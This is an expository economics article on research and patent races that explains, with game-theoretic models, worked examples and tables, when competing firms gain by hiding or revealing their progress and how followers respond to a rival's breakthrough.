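# Seeing and hiding progress in research races: information disclosure between competitors

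## Research races and what a competitor can see

A research race is a competition in which several parties spend money to reach the same innovation, and the first to reach it takes all or most of the reward. In a patent race, the textbook case, the winner gets the sole right to the invention, and a firm that finishes a month later may get nothing for years of work. Economists have studied such races since around 1980 with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. In the early models, as Grossman and Shapiro noted in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), no firm could be ahead of the others until one suddenly won. A model that allows a lead must also specify who knows about it.

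Firms do much of their research in private, so a firm may be well ahead without knowing it, or may be spending heavily on a race it has almost lost. What it believes about its rivals affects how much it spends, so rivals who understand this have reason to consider what they reveal.

### Two firms, two stages

Suppose two drug firms, A and B, are after the same patent. Each has to complete two stages: find a compound that works in the laboratory, then turn it into a medicine that is safe for patients. Completing the first stage is a breakthrough. It earns nothing by itself, but a firm cannot start the second stage without it. The first firm to complete both stages gets the patent, and the other gets nothing. If A has made its breakthrough and B has not, A is the leader and B the follower.

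Spending more improves a firm's odds of a breakthrough but does not guarantee one. Economists measure these odds by the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm completes its current stage, given that it has not done so yet. If the rate stays at 0.25 a year, the firm has roughly a 2% chance of finishing in any given month and waits four years on average. In the simplest models, the rate depends only on what the firm is spending now, so a firm that has worked on a stage for three years without success is no closer to completing it than when it started. This is a strong assumption, since real laboratories learn from their failures, but it keeps the mathematics manageable because the only part of a firm's history that matters is the number of stages it has completed.

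The cost of research rises steeply as a firm improves its odds of success. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, uses the cost $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha e^2$ per unit of time, where $e$ is the hazard rate the firm chooses, which he also calls its effort, and $\alpha$ measures how expensive research is. Doubling the hazard rate therefore quadruples the cost. Grossman and Shapiro assume rising costs of this kind because a laboratory has a limited supply of promising ideas and talented researchers.

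The solution to such a model is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no competitor gains by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy sets an effort level for every position the race might reach. Following it must also be in the competitor's interest at each of those positions, which rules out threats that the competitor would not carry out.

### Effort, progress and feasibility

A firm may not know how much effort its rival is making, how much progress the rival has made, or whether the innovation is possible at all. Effort is the money and staff a firm commits, and progress is the number of stages it has completed. A firm could count the scientists its rival has hired and still not know whether they have found anything.

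Whether a firm can hide its progress may depend on whether its rival can see its effort. In Kocourek's benchmark race, firms see each other's progress but not each other's effort. Hiding effort loses no information here, because each firm can work out what the other will do from how far each has progressed. When he hides progress, he has to hide effort too, because a firm changes its effort when it makes a breakthrough, and a rival who saw the change might infer the breakthrough.

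In the contest that Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir analyse in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, the first stage may be impossible, and nobody knows at the start whether it is. A competitor with no results cannot tell whether it has been unlucky or is attempting something that cannot be done. News of a rival's breakthrough shows that the stage is possible, which is a reason to work harder (the encouragement effect). It also shows that the rival is ahead, which is a reason to work less (the discouragement effect). To look at the discouragement effect on its own, we assume for now that both firms know the drug can be made.

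### When both firms can see the score

The benchmark case is public progress: each firm sees at once when the other makes a breakthrough. Write $v_{yz}$ for the expected payoff, net of research costs still to come, of a firm that has completed $y$ stages while its rival has completed $z$. In Kocourek's version the firm's best effort is

$$e_{yz} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(v_{y+1,z} - v_{yz}\right).$$

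The bracket is the gain from completing the current stage, which is the firm's payoff afterwards minus its payoff now. The firm adds effort until the cost of a little more, $\alpha e$ per unit, equals the expected gain from it. Effort is therefore proportional to the gain from completing the stage. The size of the final prize affects effort only through that gain, so a firm chasing an enormous prize will do very little if completing the stage hardly improves its position.

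To find the payoffs, one works backwards from the end. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, did this with numbers for a race without discounting, meaning that the firms do not mind waiting for the prize. With a prize of 1 and $\alpha$ equal to 1, his efforts and the payoffs that go with them are these:

| Position of the firm | Expected payoff now | Payoff after completing its current stage | Effort (hazard rate) |
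|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has a breakthrough | 0.263 | 0.622 | 0.359 |
| Only the rival has one | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Only this firm has one | 0.622 | 1 | 0.378 |
| Both firms have one | 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 |

The follower reduces its effort once its rival has made a breakthrough, because it has less to gain from making one itself. Before either firm had a breakthrough, making one would have raised a firm's payoff from 0.263 to 0.622, a gain of 0.359, because it would have taken the lead. Once the rival is ahead, a breakthrough only brings the follower level, and the two firms then compete hard and at high expense for the last stage. That position is worth 0.333. The follower's current payoff has also fallen, to 0.083, but by less, so the gain from a breakthrough is now only 0.250.

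By contrast, the leader nearly doubles its effort when its rival catches up. Winning is worth 1 in either case, but the leader's expected payoff before finishing falls from 0.622 to 0.333 once the rival completes the first stage. Finishing therefore adds 0.667 instead of 0.378, so the leader has much more to lose by being slow. Each firm also speeds up in response to the other.

Kocourek proved that both results hold in his version at any positive discount rate. A firm without a breakthrough works less once its rival has one, and a firm with a breakthrough works more once its rival has one too. Announcing a breakthrough can therefore slow a rival or spur it on, depending on whether the rival already has one.

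A firm that is one stage ahead wins about 80% of the time. It has about a 60% chance of completing a stage before the follower does, which ends the race, and an even chance of winning if the follower completes one first. The two firms' expected payoffs at the start add up to 0.526, so on average they spend nearly half of the prize on research.

In races with more than two stages, a leader can relax too. Vickers also solved the race with three stages. A firm with all three still to do works at 0.299 when its rival is level, 0.190 when the rival is one stage ahead, and 0.069 when the rival has only the last stage left. But a firm on its last stage works at 0.378 if its rival has two stages to go and at only 0.170 if the rival has three, because it can see that the rival is not close behind and slower research costs less. Harris and Vickers found a similar pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty*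 (1987): the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. They showed this for a race with a single measure of position, and for a two-dimensional race only under certain conditions.

### How firm is the discouragement effect?

Most arguments about showing and hiding progress rely on the result that the follower cuts its effort, so it matters how much that result depends on the details.

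Whether a player who falls behind keeps competing depends heavily on luck. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, compares races made up of separate battles, where the first player to win a given number of battles takes a prize of 1. If a player's chance of winning each battle equals its share of the total effort, a final battle between tied players is worth 1/4 to each. A player who is one battle behind, with the rival one win from victory, is then fighting for that 1/4, while the leader is fighting for the remaining 3/4. If instead the player who puts in more effort always wins the battle, tied players put so much effort into a final battle that it is worth nothing to either of them. The player behind then gains nothing by catching up and gives up at once. Research involves plenty of luck, so complete surrender is probably the less realistic case.

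The results also depend on the shape of the costs. Grossman and Shapiro allowed any cost that rises ever more steeply with effort, plus a fixed cost of staying in the race. They still proved that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder when the follower catches up. They could not prove how either firm responds to the first breakthrough. The follower then has less to gain, which lowers its effort, but if the leader speeds up, the follower may want to speed up too. In their simulations, with prizes from 20 to 500 and fixed costs from 10 to 200, the follower never sped up and sometimes dropped out. They did construct an example, with only two possible speeds, in which both firms work slowly until one makes a breakthrough and then both work fast. Discouragement of the follower therefore looks like the normal outcome, though Kocourek's proof of it relies on his particular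 cost formula.

Economists also use "discouragement effect" for a broader claim, that contests between unequal players produce less total effort than contests between equals. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, showed that this claim has no robust theoretical foundation in static contests, where players cannot react to each other's progress. In some widely used models, inequality can raise total effort. This result does not apply to the follower's response in a race with stages, but it is a reason not to treat the effect as a general law of competition.

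### Inferring what a firm cannot see

If A cannot see B's progress, A has to estimate it. The standard tool is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In a race, the evidence is often just that nothing has happened.

Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B already has its breakthrough. Over the next month, B has a 10% chance of making the breakthrough if it hasn't yet, and a 20% chance of finishing the second stage and winning if it has. If the month passes and nobody wins, how likely should A think it is that B now has the breakthrough?

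In 100 races that look like this to A, B begins the month without a breakthrough in 60 and makes one in 6 of those. In the other 40, B already has its breakthrough, and in 8 of those it finishes and takes the patent. A would have heard about the patent, so its own race cannot be one of those 8. B has a breakthrough in 38 of the remaining 92 races (6 new breakthroughs and 32 older ones), so A should put the probability that B has a breakthrough at 38/92, or about 41%.

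A's estimate of the probability that B has made its breakthrough therefore barely changes. B has had more time to make one, but if it had, it would have had a fair chance of winning by now, and it has not won. If A ignored the fact that B has not won and counted only B's chances of progress, its estimate would be 46%. By the same reasoning, each month without results makes it somewhat more likely that the project is not feasible.

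### A rival seen with a delay

In an early economic study of what rivals can observe, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examined when a small head start is enough to drive a rival out. Unlike the firms in the drug race above, those in their first example build up experience, and more experience always means a higher chance of success. If the prize is too small to support two firms to the end, the one that started later drops out at once, because both firms know it can never become the favourite. This happens even if it started only a moment later and would have had almost the same chance of winning.

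A delay in seeing the rival's effort changes this. In another of their examples, research takes a fixed number of steps and involves no luck. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one. Each firm learns what the other did only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

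For example, suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1, and two steps cost 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader were sure to take one step, the follower would spend 3 to take two and tie, which would give it an even chance of the prize, worth 5. But if the leader expected that, it would take two steps itself and win outright. Both therefore have to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader takes one step 60% of the time and the follower takes two steps 40% of the time. The follower then draws level in about a quarter of such races, and in a longer race it can go on to pull ahead.

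In this model, a follower two or more steps behind gives up because it cannot close the gap before the leader notices, and the leader then continues at the cheaper pace. A shorter delay in observing rivals reduces the gap that a follower can close unnoticed. As the delay approaches zero, any lead becomes decisive, so competition persists only because firms observe each other imperfectly.

Fudenberg and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from their example, in which the follower's expected payoff is always zero. They expected that to change if research involved enough luck and the delay was long enough. When progress depends on luck, a delay in seeing progress is harder to model than a delay in seeing effort. Grossman and Shapiro called such delays "realistic" but left them out because each firm would then be continually revising its beliefs and its effort.

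## How competitors behave when progress is hidden

Hiding a lead preserves only part of the follower's effort. A follower cuts its effort when it learns that it is behind, but a firm with no news of its rival also slows down over time, because it knows the rival has been working and comes to suspect that it has fallen behind. A firm that is in fact level slows down for the same reason.

Kocourek calculated the size of these effects in the two-stage race between two firms. When progress is private, each firm sees its own breakthrough but not its rival's progress or effort, and it cannot prove its breakthrough to the rival. A firm learns nothing from its rival until the rival wins.

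### What a firm infers from silence

Let $p$ be the probability, in one firm's estimate, that its rival already has a breakthrough, given that nobody has won yet. Write $e_0$ for the rival's effort before its breakthrough and $e_1$ for its effort afterwards, both measured as hazard rates. The estimate then changes at the rate

$$\dot p = (1-p)(e_0 - p\,e_1).$$

As in the earlier drug race example, the rival's chance of a breakthrough, $e_0$, raises $p$, and the fact that it has not won lowers $p$, with a strength of $p\,e_1$. In that example, $p$ rises by 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.012 over the month.

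Both firms start without a breakthrough, so $p$ starts at 0 and rises until the downward push $p\,e_1$ equals $e_0$. It then settles at $e_0/e_1$, which is below 1 because a firm works harder after its breakthrough than before it. When the firms barely discount the future, Kocourek's equations imply that $p$ can reach at most $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, from a level start. A firm without a breakthrough therefore never becomes sure that it is behind, and at most thinks this is slightly more likely than not.

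### Effort before and after a breakthrough

A firm still sets its effort in proportion to what completing the current stage would gain it. What has changed is that its expected payoffs now move over time, along with its estimate of the rival. For a firm that has its breakthrough, the expected payoff $v_1$ obeys

$$-\dot v_1 = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}e_1^2 - (r + p\,e_1)\,v_1,$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. The first term on the right is what the firm gains from its own research, net of cost, when it chooses its effort well. The second is what it loses by waiting and by the chance, $p\,e_1$ per unit of time, that the rival wins now and leaves it with nothing. The payoff $v_0$ of a firm without a breakthrough obeys the same equation, with $e_0$ in place of $e_1$ in the first term.

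This is hard to solve because the estimate is calculated forward from a known starting point, while the payoffs depend on what happens later. Kocourek proved that every solution must approach the same steady state, and that there is exactly one equilibrium in which both firms follow the same strategy. In that equilibrium, a firm works less and less until it makes a breakthrough. Its effort then jumps and keeps rising until one of the firms wins.

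The table sets this beside the race with public progress. It comes from solving his equations numerically with a prize of 1, $\alpha$ equal to 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. (Vickers's figures for public progress were slightly different because his firms did not discount.)

| The firm's own progress | Public: rival has no breakthrough | Public: rival has one | Private: start of the race | Private: late in the race |
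|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.352 | 0.249 | 0.342 | 0.304 |
| One breakthrough | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.478 | 0.582 |

A firm without a breakthrough reduces its effort as the race goes on because making one becomes less valuable. A firm that makes its breakthrough at the very start can expect a payoff of 0.522, compared with 0.418 if it does so much later, when the rival may well have one too. The expected payoff of a firm that still has no breakthrough falls by less, from 0.180 to 0.114, so the gain from a breakthrough shrinks from 0.342 to 0.304. By contrast, as a firm that already has a breakthrough comes to think it more likely that the rival is level, its lead is worth less to it and it gains more by finishing at once.

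When progress is public, the follower's effort drops from 0.352 to 0.249 as soon as its rival succeeds. If progress is private, the follower's effort does not change at that moment and stays between 0.342 and 0.304. Secrecy thus prevents about nine-tenths of the drop if the rival succeeds early in the race, but only about half if the rival succeeds late. However, secrecy lowers effort when neither firm has a breakthrough. Late in the race both firms work at 0.304, whereas they would work at 0.352 if they could see that they were level.

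In this example, a firm's effort when progress is hidden is close to an average of its efforts when progress is public, weighted by its estimate of where the rival stands. Late in the race that estimate is 0.52, so the effort of a firm without a breakthrough is about midway between what it would be if the firm knew it was level and what it would be if it knew it was behind. Firms that are level on the last stage each make an effort of at most 0.582, compared with 0.696 if they knew they were level. A leader whose follower is still far behind works harder than it needs to.

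### When the lead is public and the follower's progress is not

Suppose everyone knows that firm A has its breakthrough, but A cannot see whether B has caught up. Kocourek showed that A then works harder over time, because it thinks B is increasingly likely to have caught up. If B still has no breakthrough, it works less over time. B learns nothing new about A's progress, but it knows that A is growing more worried and speeding up, which worsens B's prospects.

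Even so, B works harder than it would if A could see its progress. With the same prize, cost and discount rate as in the table, B's effort before its breakthrough falls towards 0.276 but never below it, compared with 0.249 when both firms see everything. A breakthrough is worth more to B when it is hidden, because A's effort then climbs only as far as 0.569, whereas A would immediately raise its effort from 0.469 to 0.696 if it saw B catch up. A follower that knows it is behind can therefore still gain from secrecy, as long as its own progress is hidden.

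The hidden follower also has the higher expected payoff once it has caught up. Late in such a race, with both firms one stage from the patent, A estimates its own expected payoff at 0.431 because it still thinks B is probably behind. A's true expected payoff is 0.305. B knows that the firms are level, works harder than A, and has an expected payoff of 0.333.

In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2024) reached a similar result for a contest with a deadline. The leader begins with a breakthrough and the follower without one. The leader overvalues the present and so tends to put off work. The organiser either announces the follower's first breakthrough as soon as it happens or announces only the final winner. In equilibrium, the leader starts working at some point and continues to the end, while a follower without a breakthrough gives up before the deadline. Hiding the follower's breakthrough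 from the leader never makes the follower give up earlier, because an announcement would prompt the leader to start sooner and so make the breakthrough less valuable to the follower.

The effect of secrecy on the leader is less clear. Without announcements, the leader starts later than it would if it heard that the follower had caught up, but earlier than if it knew that the follower had not. The model makes the special assumptions that effort is all or nothing and that the leader procrastinates, although Chen and Liu point out that the pattern of starting late and stopping early depends more on the deadline than on the procrastination.

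A firm's belief changes differently when its rival is only probably ahead, perhaps because the rival started its research earlier. In the formula for $\dot p$, the factor $1-p$ is zero when $p$ is 1, so a firm that is certain its rival is ahead stays certain however long the rival takes. If the firm instead thinks this 80% likely, then at the late-race efforts in the table $p\,e_1$ is about 0.47 and $e_0$ only 0.30, so its estimate falls. Each month that the rival fails to win makes it less likely that the rival was ever ahead.

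Kocourek found that a firm facing a probable leader eventually becomes more hopeful, and its effort then changes direction. Its effort starts to rise again if it has no breakthrough, but starts to fall if it has one, because it is less afraid of being beaten to the finish. He derived this from the equations' behavior near the steady state, so it describes the later part of a race and may not apply to the beginning.

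### A follower that would quit

In Kocourek's race no firm drops out, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. Secrecy can preserve more effort when a follower would quit on seeing a rival ahead. Bimpikis and colleagues analyse a contest in which each firm chooses an effort from 0 to 1, paying $c$ per unit of time at full effort and proportionately less below it. At full effort, a firm completes the first stage at rate $\lambda$ and the second at rate $\mu$. The first firm to complete both wins the whole prize $R$. Assume also that the innovation is certain to be feasible, so that only competition can discourage a firm.

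A follower that catches up will have an even chance in the last stage, which is worth $(\mu R - c)/(2\mu + r)$ to it. It catches up at rate $\lambda$ and pays $c$ for trying, so it stays in the race only if $\lambda$ times that payoff covers $c$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$R \ge \frac{c}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{2\mu + r}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$, $c = 1$ and $r = 0$, the first stage takes one unit of time on average at full speed and the second takes two. The lowest prize that keeps the follower in is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. If the prize is 3.9, drawing level is worth 0.95, so the follower's expected gain per unit of time is 0.95, which is less than its cost of 1. A follower that can see it is behind therefore quits, and the leader finishes alone.

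A firm that cannot see its rival's progress has more reason to continue, because it may still be first. A breakthrough is worth 0.95 if the rival already has one, and 1.27 if the rival has none and keeps working at full speed. Research is worthwhile as long as the average of these two values, weighted by the firm's estimate $p$ of the probability that it is behind, is at least 1, which is true until $p$ reaches 0.84. The estimate follows the same rule as before, here $\dot p = (1-p)(1 - 0.5p)$, and reaches 0.84 after about 2.6 units of time.

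That calculation assumes that the rival never slows down. But the rival is making the same calculation, and if it slows too, getting ahead is worth more, so it makes sense for a firm to continue for longer. In the equilibrium that Bimpikis and colleagues describe, a firm without a breakthrough works at full speed until a certain time and then drops to a lower speed that keeps the estimate $p$ constant. In the example this happens when $p$ reaches 0.90, after about 3.4 units of time, and effort then falls to 0.45. At that point a breakthrough is worth (0.5 × 3.9 − 1)/(0.5 × 1.9) = 1, exactly what it costs, so the firm is willing to keep going at reduced speed, and neither firm ever quits.

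Bimpikis and colleagues describe this equilibrium for contests whose second stage is shorter than the first. The same strategies are an equilibrium in the example, where the second stage is longer. The example has no discounting, and neither firm can see the other's effort.

With a prize of 3.9, then, secrecy does almost everything one could ask of it. Both firms work at full speed for 3.4 units of time, by which point it is very unlikely that neither has a breakthrough. With smaller prizes a firm loses heart much sooner. The general rule is that full effort ends when $1-p$ equals $\lambda/c$ times the amount by which the prize falls short of 4, and effort then drops to $p\mu/\lambda$. Working this through for three prizes gives the following:

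| Prize | Full effort ends after | Estimated chance of being behind by then | Effort afterwards | Average time until one firm wins | Each firm's expected payoff, private progress | Each firm's expected payoff, public progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 0.3 | 25% | 0.125 | 4.1 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| 3.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 3.9 | 3.4 | 90% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

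When progress is public, the average time until one firm wins is 2.5, whether the prize is 3.25, 3.5 or 3.9. Both firms race at full speed for the first breakthrough, which takes 0.5 on average. The follower then quits, and the leader needs another 2 on average to finish. Secrecy shortens the average time to win by more than a quarter when the prize is 3.9 and only slightly when it is 3.5, but lengthens it by more than half when the prize is 3.25.

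The delay occurs when firms are level but don't know it. With a prize of 3.25, each firm cuts its effort to an eighth of full speed after 0.3 units of time, and in more than half of all races neither firm has had a breakthrough by then. If progress were public, both would see that they were level and keep going. With a prize of 3.5, the firms are still level when they slow down in about a fifth of races, and with a prize of 3.9, in about one in a thousand. Bimpikis and colleagues found that a sponsor can often reduce the harm by using silent periods and then announcing where everyone stands.

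In this example, seeing the leader makes no difference for prizes of 4 or more, because the follower would stay in anyway. For prizes below 3, no firm would start. Kocourek makes a related point about an earlier model of private progress by Gordon (2011). Firms in that model can choose only high or low effort, so news of a rival's breakthrough matters only when it makes a firm switch between them. He also notes that such a race may have several equilibria or none, which was one of his reasons for letting effort vary smoothly.

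### Whether the firms themselves gain

Anyone who wants the innovation soon benefits when followers keep working, but the firms pay for that work, so their interests may differ. Kocourek compared a firm's expected payoff at the start of the race under public and private progress. Because the two firms are identical, whatever is better for one at that point is better for both.

Firms do better with private progress when $\alpha r/v$ is below about 0.146, where $v$ is the value of the patent, and with public progress when it is above. This ratio is higher when research is expensive, the firms are impatient or the patent is less valuable. At the threshold, a firm with no rival could expect the project to earn it about 29% of the patent's value after paying for its research. If a lone firm could expect more than that, secrecy is better for the racing firms.

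Kocourek identifies two opposing effects of hiding progress. Firms that know less about each other choose their efforts less well, but they may also compete less fiercely, as they do when both are on the last stage and neither knows it. Costly research probably favours openness, because fewer races then reach the point where both firms are on the last stage, while a follower that doesn't know its rival's progress can overspend for a long time.

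Both effects are small. Over the whole range he examined, the payoff under private progress stays within roughly half a percent of the payoff under public progress. Firms that can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough do at least as well as under either arrangement.

In the example based on Bimpikis and colleagues, each firm competing for a prize of 3.9 has an expected payoff of 0.45 when progress is public and only 0.12 when it is private. When a follower sees that it is behind and quits, both firms benefit: the follower stops spending on a race it will probably lose, and the leader no longer faces competition. Secrecy keeps both firms spending until the end, so the sponsor gets its innovation sooner, but most of the prize goes on duplicated research.

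The gain or loss from secrecy depends largely on how a firm responds to bad news. Secrecy hardly affects what firms earn if they respond by trimming their budgets, as in Kocourek's race, but it can cost them most of their profit if they respond by closing the project. A large company that can move researchers between projects is probably closer to Kocourek's case, while a start-up with a single project is probably closer to the second. Neither model counts the value of an earlier invention to anyone other than the firms.

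Secrecy can also hurt firms when they would all prefer to go slower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed of development at every moment. If new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a long enough delay in noticing that a rival has stopped can keep both firms racing forever.

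## Revealing progress to discourage a rival

A firm with a secret breakthrough can reveal it at any time. In the two-stage drug race, firm A might have an outside auditor confirm that its compound works and then publish the result. The news slows firm B down if B has no compound yet, which makes A's lead safer. But B may also have a compound, in which case the news makes it work harder.

Either way, A reveals its progress to B without learning B's in return.

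If a bare claim were enough to slow B down, a firm with no breakthrough would make the same claim, and B would learn to ignore it. Kocourek therefore studies disclosures that rivals can verify. His examples are a drug company that publishes audited trial results without describing the drug, Samsung's video of a working folding phone, and SpaceX's launches, which show what its rockets can do but not how they do it. He also assumes no spillover, meaning that the rival learns that the breakthrough exists but nothing that would help it make its own.

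### When revealing pays

Kocourek proved that a firm never reveals a breakthrough once its rival has revealed one. With the prize, cost and discount rate used in the earlier tables, a follower that has caught up would lower its expected payoff from 0.333 to 0.304 by revealing late in the race, because the leader would speed up. So the first firm to reveal can expect no disclosure from its rival before one of them wins.

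Before anyone has revealed, the decision to reveal depends on where the rival probably stands. Suppose that A considers revealing late in a race with the same prize, cost and discount rate. The news lowers B's effort from 0.304 to about 0.27 if B has no breakthrough, and raises it from 0.582 to about 0.67 if B has one. A thinks these two cases are about equally likely, so revealing makes B work harder on average, and the extra effort comes in the case where B could win at any moment.

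Early in the race the balance is better for A, because B almost certainly has nothing yet. But B may still catch up later, and it will then race harder against a leader it knows about. Revealing pays only if B is likely to stay behind for a long time, which means that the research has to be difficult. Kocourek measures difficulty by $\alpha r/v$, the cost of research times the discount rate, divided by the value of the patent. Firms behave as follows:

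| Difficulty $\alpha r/v$ | Firm that makes a breakthrough before anyone has revealed one | Expected payoff of a firm with no rival, as a share of the patent's value | Average time a firm with no rival would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.111 | Never reveals it | Above 34.8% | Under 7 years |
| 0.111 to 0.171 | Reveals it with some probability, up to a certain time | 26.3% to 34.8% | 7 to 9.6 years |
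| Above 0.171 | Reveals it at once | Below 26.3% | Over 9.6 years |

Kocourek reports the payoffs in the third column because nobody can observe a project's difficulty directly, but a firm may have some idea of what the project would earn without competition. The times in the last column follow from his equations if firms discount the future at 10% a year. At that rate, firms would announce progress on a drug that would take a lone firm a decade to develop, and keep quiet about a two-year software project. The running example, with a difficulty of 0.1, falls just inside the range where firms never reveal progress.

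There are two thresholds because revealing is less attractive to a firm that expects its rival to announce any breakthrough at once. Such a firm has a reason to wait, since the rival may announce first and leave it better informed. Between the thresholds, if neither firm revealed, one would gain by revealing, and if both always revealed, one would gain by holding back. In equilibrium each firm therefore randomises, revealing with a probability that leaves its rival indifferent between revealing and staying silent. This probability falls over time until it reaches zero, after which nobody reveals. Kocourek compares the situation to a war of attrition, in which each side hopes that the other will give in first.

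He proved the rule about never revealing second and the conditions each type of equilibrium must satisfy. He solved the equations numerically to get the thresholds, to find that exactly one of the three patterns exists at each level of difficulty, and to rank what firms earn under different arrangements.

That ranking implies that firms sometimes hide a breakthrough when both would have been better off under a disclosure rule. At any difficulty above about 0.033, a firm at the start of the race has a higher expected payoff if the first breakthrough always becomes public and later ones stay hidden than if every breakthrough stays hidden. Yet below 0.111 no firm chooses to reveal, because once it has a breakthrough, the benefit the rule would have brought it earlier no longer matters to it. Kocourek concludes that policy should encourage disclosure when difficulty is between about 0.033 and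 0.171.

With the patent's value and the discount rate both set to 1, two firms with a cost parameter of 0.1 never reveal a breakthrough, and two firms with 0.2 reveal it immediately. If one firm has 0.1 and the other 0.2, the lower-cost firm reveals its breakthrough up to a certain time, because its slower rival probably has none, while the higher-cost firm never reveals. A firm is also more willing to reveal if both firms believe it had a head start. Kocourek found the same three patterns when he made costs rise more or less steeply with effort than in his basic model.

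### What a rival can infer from silence

Glaeser and Landsman (2019) recount in *Deterrent Disclosure* that early models of disclosure predicted managers would reveal what they know because investors would otherwise assume the worst. In these models, companies with good results publish them, so investors mark down the companies that do not. The best of those then publish too, and this continues until nearly every company has published.

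This does not happen in a research race because a firm cannot prove that it lacks a breakthrough. A laboratory can show an auditor a compound that works, but it cannot show that it has no such compound hidden somewhere else. A firm that is hiding a success therefore looks just like one that has had none, and its rival can only go by what it expects such a firm to do. Let $\theta$ be the hazard rate at which the rival expects the firm to announce a breakthrough. The formula for the rival's estimate $p$ that the firm already has one then gains a term:

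$$\dot p = (1-p)(e_0 - p\,e_1 - \theta).$$

If firms never reveal a breakthrough, $\theta$ is zero and the estimate rises as it does in any race with private progress. If they reveal it at once, $\theta$ equals $e_0$ and the estimate stays at zero, because the rival would have heard of any success. Both firms then work at a constant pace until one announces a breakthrough. If a firm hid its breakthrough instead, its rival would go on believing that it had none.

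Silence is therefore always safe, and a firm reveals a breakthrough only if the news itself slows its rival down. But Kocourek points out that in Gordon's *Publishing to deter* (2011), which models effort as either high or low, a follower already working at the low level might not react.

### When the disclosure helps the rival

In practice, a convincing disclosure usually reveals some knowledge that the rival can use. The more the news would discourage the rival, the more knowledge a leader can reveal and still benefit.

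In Kocourek's race, the follower only reduces its effort. The gain from revealing is at most a few thousandths of the patent's value over the range he plots, so even a small spillover could cancel it.

In the contest of Bimpikis and colleagues, by contrast, a follower that sees it is behind quits when the prize is 3.9. A leader whose rival has no breakthrough but keeps working at full speed has an expected payoff of 1.27. If the leader proves its breakthrough, the rival quits and the leader's expected payoff rises to 1.90, which is the prize minus a research cost of 2. If the rival already has a breakthrough, the leader loses nothing by revealing its own, because such a rival is working at full speed anyway. A very informative proof might give the rival the breakthrough. Both firms would then have an expected payoff of 0.95, so revealing is still better for the leader as long as the chance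 of this is below two-thirds.

In that example, the leader would therefore want to reveal its breakthrough immediately. A contest sponsor that hides progress to keep followers working would get its innovation sooner only if it could stop the leader from proving its success.

Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008) examines the trade-off between discouraging a rival and helping it. A leader may disclose results that help its rival because doing so also shows that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the rival to drop out.

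The spillover can even make a disclosure convincing. In *Innovation and Communication* (1983), Bhattacharya and Ritter considered a firm that needs outside money for its research but cannot show investors what it knows without also showing its competitors. In their equilibrium the firm discloses part of its knowledge to convince investors, and firms that know more disclose more. Firms that know less do not copy them, because they would lose more by giving away that much knowledge than they would gain from better financing.

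Anton and Yao applied similar reasoning to disclosures aimed at a competitor. Courts sometimes rule patents invalid, so an innovator may end up competing with a firm that copies its invention. The innovator therefore benefits if that firm believes the innovator has strong capabilities, such as low production costs. It can convince the firm by disclosing technical knowledge that the firm could use.

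A firm can also discourage its rival by saying nothing when neither of them knows whether the innovation is feasible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models a race whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves this stage earns a separate reward for disclosing the solution, but disclosure lets the rival start on the second stage immediately. In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose early successes and withhold later ones, and a firm that has gone a long time without success quits.

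The firms hide late successes because a rival that has failed for a long time is about to give up. A successful firm that discloses immediately collects the first reward but has only an even chance of the second, whereas if it waits for the rival to quit, it can collect both. Disclosing would encourage the rival by showing that the problem has a solution. In Kocourek's race everyone already knows that a solution exists, so the rival learns from an announcement only that it is behind.

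### Publishing to block a patent

Publishing a result can also limit what a rival can patent. A patent office compares each application with the prior art, which is roughly everything already public, and refuses a patent on anything that is not new or would have been obvious to a specialist. Once a firm's result is part of the prior art, its rival may get a narrower patent or have to make more progress to qualify for one.

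Parchomovsky, in *Publish or Perish* (2000), argued that a firm about to lose a patent race may do better to publish its findings than to keep racing. If the publication blocks the winner's patent, the loser can go on using its own results. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, worked out when this pays. Let $x$ be the value of the patent, $s$ the share of that value left after the publication, and $b$ the follower's chance of overtaking the leader and winning. Let $m$ be the profit that the follower can make from products that the publication keeps free of patents. Before research costs, it can expect $bx$ if it stays silent and $m + bsx$ if it publishes. It therefore publishes if

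$$m > b(1-s)x.$$

Suppose the patent is worth 100, a publication would halve that value, and the follower has a 20% chance of winning. Publishing costs the follower 10 in expected value, so it pays only if the follower's earnings $m$ from products that any other company can also sell exceed 10. Lichtman and colleagues think this unlikely and expect most followers to prefer a small chance of a large prize. They assume that the intact patent is worth more than everything the two firms could earn after a publication, which keeps $m$ below 25 in this example. A follower with at least an even chance of winning would lose at least 25 by publishing, so in their model it never publishes.

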